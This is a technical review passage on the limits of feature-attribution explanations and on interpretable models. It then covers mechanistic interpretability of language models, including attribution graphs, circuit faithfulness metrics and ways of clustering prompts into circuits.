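Two models with a single feature $x$ can give it the same score even though they behave in opposite ways near the input. Let the input be $x = 0$ and the reference $x = 2$, and suppose the user wants to know how the output changes between −1 and 1. The first model rises over that range, with $f(x) = x$, and then drops to −1 at $x = 2$. The second falls, with $f(x) = -x$, and then stays at −1. Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the reference, so every complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the difference between those outputs, gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. A user who concludes from the positive score that raising $x$ raises the output is right about the first model and wrong about the second.

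"No better than guessing" therefore describes a guarantee that must hold for every model in the class, so it doesn't mean that half of all Shapley values have a misleading sign in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the reference, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ in 25% to 50% of cases.

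In one study, researchers trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. They used each method's feature scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance, although the tasks there concerned single pixels, which few people would ask about.

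The theorem matters in practice because people do draw the conclusions it rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Values near zero don't establish that without further knowledge about the model.

Several questions remain answerable. A complete score still describes a difference from the reference: in the one-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly how far the output lies above its reference level. In a linear model, the scores also reveal how the output would change. For a sufficiently small change in any smooth model, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$.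 With $n$ random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

### Narrower questions and testable claims

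Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended this line of thought. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and Shapley values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. This is consistent with the good result for the gradient, because a slope describes the model correctly at one point without limiting how the model behaves a short distance away.

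Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. A simple case shows how an assumption about the model can help. If the slope at an input is 4 and we know it changes by at most 2 for each unit moved, raising the feature by one unit must raise the output by between 3 and 5. Without a limit on how fast the slope changes, we could not infer the effect of that step from the slope.

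Another approach, used in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), is to test whether an evaluator can use an explanation to correctly predict what the model will do in unseen situations. An explanation that makes few, simple claims can pass this test easily, so the paper separately scores how much useful information each explanation contains.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine how it is tested. They describe each test by the comparisons it makes, what counts as a good result in each, and how it combines the results. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to a refused applicant, listing the principal reasons. They examine a bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons, which uses a form of Shapley value, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the method's design choices but leaves others open.

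In the earlier lending example, Anna's short time at her address lowered her score. With an average time there, her score would rise from −1.7 to 0.3, well above the cut-off of −1. This removal test is relevant to her and avoids the main problems of the image tests, because the altered applicant is realistic and the model stays the same. It would not show whether a smaller increase in her time at the address would be enough to get her above the cut-off.

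### Do explanations help people find a hidden fault?

Individual explanations revealed the text tags in the horse pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations can reveal faults of this kind when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to pictures of other classes caused it to switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

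When the researchers knew the signal and applied the explanations to pictures that contained it, the maps showed the tag and the stripes but were less effective at showing the blur. When the pictures did not contain the signal, the explanations did not conclusively distinguish faulty models from normal ones. They also highlighted the signal in models that did not rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw how strongly the model responded to named concepts, some saw the most influential training examples, and a control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect the classifier's reliance on spurious signals unless they had been warned that such signals might exist. Among those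 who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signals were visible.

The study tested only three kinds of explanation on one task, but it fits the horse case because Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at pictures containing the tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all. It bases this on comparisons of explainers on models with and without the fault, but someone checking a single model usually has no fault-free version to compare it with. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, still describes detection with standard explanation tools as challenging, particularly for complex shortcuts. It recommends methods that help experts in the subject, for example by grouping similar maps.

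Bad explanations can make people worse at understanding a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which participants studied images with a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict its decisions on other images. Their predictions were less accurate with uninformative explanations than with none.

### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and that developers should instead build models people can understand directly. The explanation of such a model is its actual calculation, so nobody has to test whether the two agree. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

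For tabular data, recent evidence gives little support to the usual argument for choosing the most accurate model and explaining it afterwards, which is that readable models predict less well. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a learned curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. LightGBM is a tree-based method like XGBoost, and both are much harder to read than an EBM.

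| Method | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| EBM | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | 3.85 |
| IAIML-A (compact) | 3.85 |
| IAIML-R (compact) | 4.55 |

On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led with an average area under the curve of 0.9094, against 0.9080 for the EBM. The paper's own compact models, the last two in the table, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points over all 40 datasets. On average, the additive form barely reduced performance, but making a model short enough to take in at a glance did reduce it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive on tabular data, but notes that they lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting together. These comparisons do not cover photographs or long texts, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

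Users can misread even an interpretable model, such as an EBM. An EBM can represent the switch example exactly. If training fits the single-feature curves first and then the pairs, the curve for $x_1$ will be $0.9x_1$. At our usual input, with $g = 0$ and $x_1 = 1.5$, the model would display +1.35 for $x_1$ and −1.35 for the pair of $g$ and $x_1$. A user has to add the two to see that $x_1$ has no effect. Unlike a Shapley value, both numbers are part of the model's calculation, so the user can check the sum.

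Rudin's advice also can't help someone who has no say in which model a lender uses. And a model that people can understand can still learn the wrong thing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) examines image classifiers that base their decisions on concepts a person can inspect. These classifiers also learn shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The paper proposes showing people the concepts, asking them to mark the irrelevant ones, and retraining the model without those.

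## One prompt or many: the same distinction in language models

An explanation of a language model can score the words of the prompt, as LRP does, or the parts of the network that process them. Here too, researchers can trace how the model produced one output for one prompt, or look for the parts that matter on average over many prompts of the same kind.

### Tokens, internal features and circuits

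A language model reads its prompt as tokens and gives every possible next token a score. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, process each token separately.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the internal features. One may be active on the word "digital", and another when the model is about to name a sport. Unlike petal length or income,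 these features have no names, so people have to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that accounts for some behaviour of the model. The parts can be attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or internal features.

### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the attribution graph at the AI company Anthropic. It describes how a model arrives at one token after one prompt. They build it in four steps:

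1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder, whose internal features imitate the outputs of the MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.
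3. For the prompt in question, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, and hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others, and remove the parts with little influence on the output.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

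$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. If $a_s = 2$ and $w_{s \to t} = 0.5$, the edge is 1. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each edge is a contribution in the sense used for linear models, with an inactive source as the reference.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the weak ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 20% less of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar features by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended the method.

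### Testing the graph for 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing* examines the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. The graph contains parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths single out 95.

The graph describes the local replacement model, which might work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This answer kept the correct tens digit and ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because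 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The test therefore supports two separate paths more strongly than it supports any detailed account of the digits.

These tests are also fairly lenient. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed while they changed the features, so they could not see effects that pass through attention. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a broader comparison, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. After a change, the local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

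### When a graph explains little

Holding attention fixed has the same drawback here as in LRP. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. The model probably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph leaves this reason out. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases where this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless", and that they chose case studies where attention was not central.

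A graph also shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the model wrongly recognises a name and invents an answer, the suppressed features are part of the explanation, but the graph doesn't show them.

According to Knowledge Atlas, a personal website of research notes, Anthropic's attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. This figure is second-hand and "satisfying" is a judgement, so it can't be compared with the 50% agreement between the replacement model and the original. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and rate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, passed the 10 rated highest to people, and presents two as interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before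 the model under study wrote "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so two in 1,000 isn't a success rate.

### One circuit for a whole task

An older approach starts from a task instead of a prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found for this task has 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these classes: name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one.

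To test such a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it, for example with averages over sentences containing other names. They then compare how clearly the model still prefers the right name:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{margin with the circuit alone}}{\text{margin of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

The margin is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The circuit for indirect objects reached 87%.

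Later methods find circuits automatically. They estimate the effect of every connection on every prompt, average over the prompts, and add connections, strongest first, until the circuit reaches a set level of faithfulness, often 80%. In the switch example, $x_1$ alone accounts for 81% of the variance of the output, so a search that stopped at 80% would return neither $x_2$ nor the switch.

### What the average hides

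The 87% comes from averaging the margins over all prompts before dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the percentage for each prompt first and got a substantially higher average. Two invented prompts are enough to produce a large gap:

| | Margin of the full model | Margin with the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
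| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average the margins, then divide | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Divide, then average the percentages | – | – | 288% |

On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The most extreme scores are weaker evidence for this, because a small difference becomes a huge percentage when the full model's margin is near zero. Near-zero margins don't explain their finding that the circuit was consistently more faithful when the right name came second in the sentence rather than first.

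A good average can also come from two mechanisms in one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other asked what a certain box contains, after a list of objects and boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each with 5% of the model's connections, and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model:

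| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. But 98% of its connections also appear in one or both of the specialised circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms side by side. Similarly, a circuit with both branches of the switch example would reproduce every output, but we couldn't tell from it which branch a given input used.

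Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit worked are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. The 7 pairs in which neither worked are the best evidence that a model solves one task in different ways.

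### How much do single-prompt circuits share?

How much the circuits for different prompts overlap depends heavily on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's common circuit as the parts that occur in at least half of these circuits. The median share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the common circuit was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for single neurons.

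The first figure suggests that an average describes individual prompts well, but these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own common circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks that appear in every task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points.

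Li and Subramani found internal features in Gemma 2 2B to be only slightly more consistent across prompts than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a different type of feature, similarly found that no feature was active on all twelve prompts they wrote that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". The twelve prompts may still share a mechanism, because a large transcoder can split one concept into many narrow features. Two graphs can therefore differ in every feature and still describe much the same process.

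The choice of method also matters. Li and Subramani scored the parts with a variant of integrated gradients and a method based on LRP. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks shared 23% of the parts found in either, while the integrated-gradient circuits of two different tasks shared 56%.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

The replacement model contains something similar to a linear model's single list of weights. Each internal feature writes to the residual stream in fixed directions and reads from it in a fixed direction. One can therefore calculate the direct connection between two features without any prompt:

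$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers between the two features. Ameisen and colleagues call $V_{st}$ a virtual weight and use these weights as "global weights", which are the same for all prompts.

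In practice these weights are harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt. Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and a feature for "say the name of a game" read the direction $(1, 0)$. A chess feature that writes $(1, 0)$ has a virtual weight of 1 to the game feature. A volcano feature that writes $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a weight of 0.8, even if the volcano and game features are never active in the same text and the connection never affects an output. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a real "say a game name" feature, many were unrelated to games or hard to understand.

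An attribution graph avoids most of this, because an inactive feature has an activation of zero and so has no outgoing edges. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The graph also includes the connections through attention on its prompt. The virtual weights leave these connections out because they change from prompt to prompt.

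One remedy is to bring the prompts back in and weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

This removes the volcano, because the average of $a_t a_s$ is zero. It made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it gave some tiny virtual weights large values, so the result depends strongly on which features occur together. It also handles suppression badly. If a feature with a weight of −1 always keeps the game feature inactive, the two are never active together, so the formula removes a connection that matters.

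Another remedy is to narrow the range of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions with numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5, which extends the account of 36 + 59 to other sums. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check what a feature does on every possible problem. Even so, they at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature when relying on ordinary text examples.

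### Combining the accounts of single prompts

Since 2025, several groups have tried to build general accounts from single prompts. Some of this work mainly saves labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sorts the nodes of attribution graphs into labelled groups, a task Ameisen and colleagues had done by hand. *ADAG* (2026) traces a set of questions about capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, sorts the parts it finds into 64 groups, and describes them automatically.

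*Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools the scores of a feature over $m$ phrasings of the same fact. If $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ on phrasing $p$, the pooled score is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = \tfrac12$ the pooled score is higher for features that recur across phrasings, and with $\rho = 2$ it is higher for features that respond strongly to any one of them. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. The second feature's pooled score is 0.25 with $\rho = \tfrac12$ and 2 with $\rho = 2$, while the first feature's is 1 both times. Reporting both pooled scores shows this difference, which the mean hides. However, the method discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, so it cannot report an effect that reverses with the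 wording.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compared whole circuits. They traced a circuit for each indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly, measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared, and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups according to which name came first. In Pythia 160M, another small model, they fell into more and smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence. Prompts for the same task can therefore need to be grouped differently for each model.

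To summarise a group, Franco and colleagues choose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, so the summary is always a real prompt's circuit rather than an average. The circuits chosen for the two GPT-2 groups share many parts, including one name-mover head, but that head receives very different signals in each. The signal marks the right name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, but when it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This may be related to Miller and colleagues' finding that the older circuit works better when the right name comes second, though neither paper tests the connection. The method traces why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out, but it does not trace what caused the MLPs' signals. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call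 them suggestive. By their statistical test, the descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B.

Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. They list the connections that matter for each prompt, cluster the prompts by these lists, and search for one circuit per cluster with the usual method. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within single tasks, the clustering largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so weakly. With random groups of prompts, the circuits covered different variants in two of the seven. In the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

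The researchers also gave the method the expected number of variants within a task, because it otherwise split the prompts too finely. Someone studying a new task would not know that number. There is also no good way yet to assign a new prompt to one of the clusters, which a user would need to do before applying a cluster's circuit to a single output.
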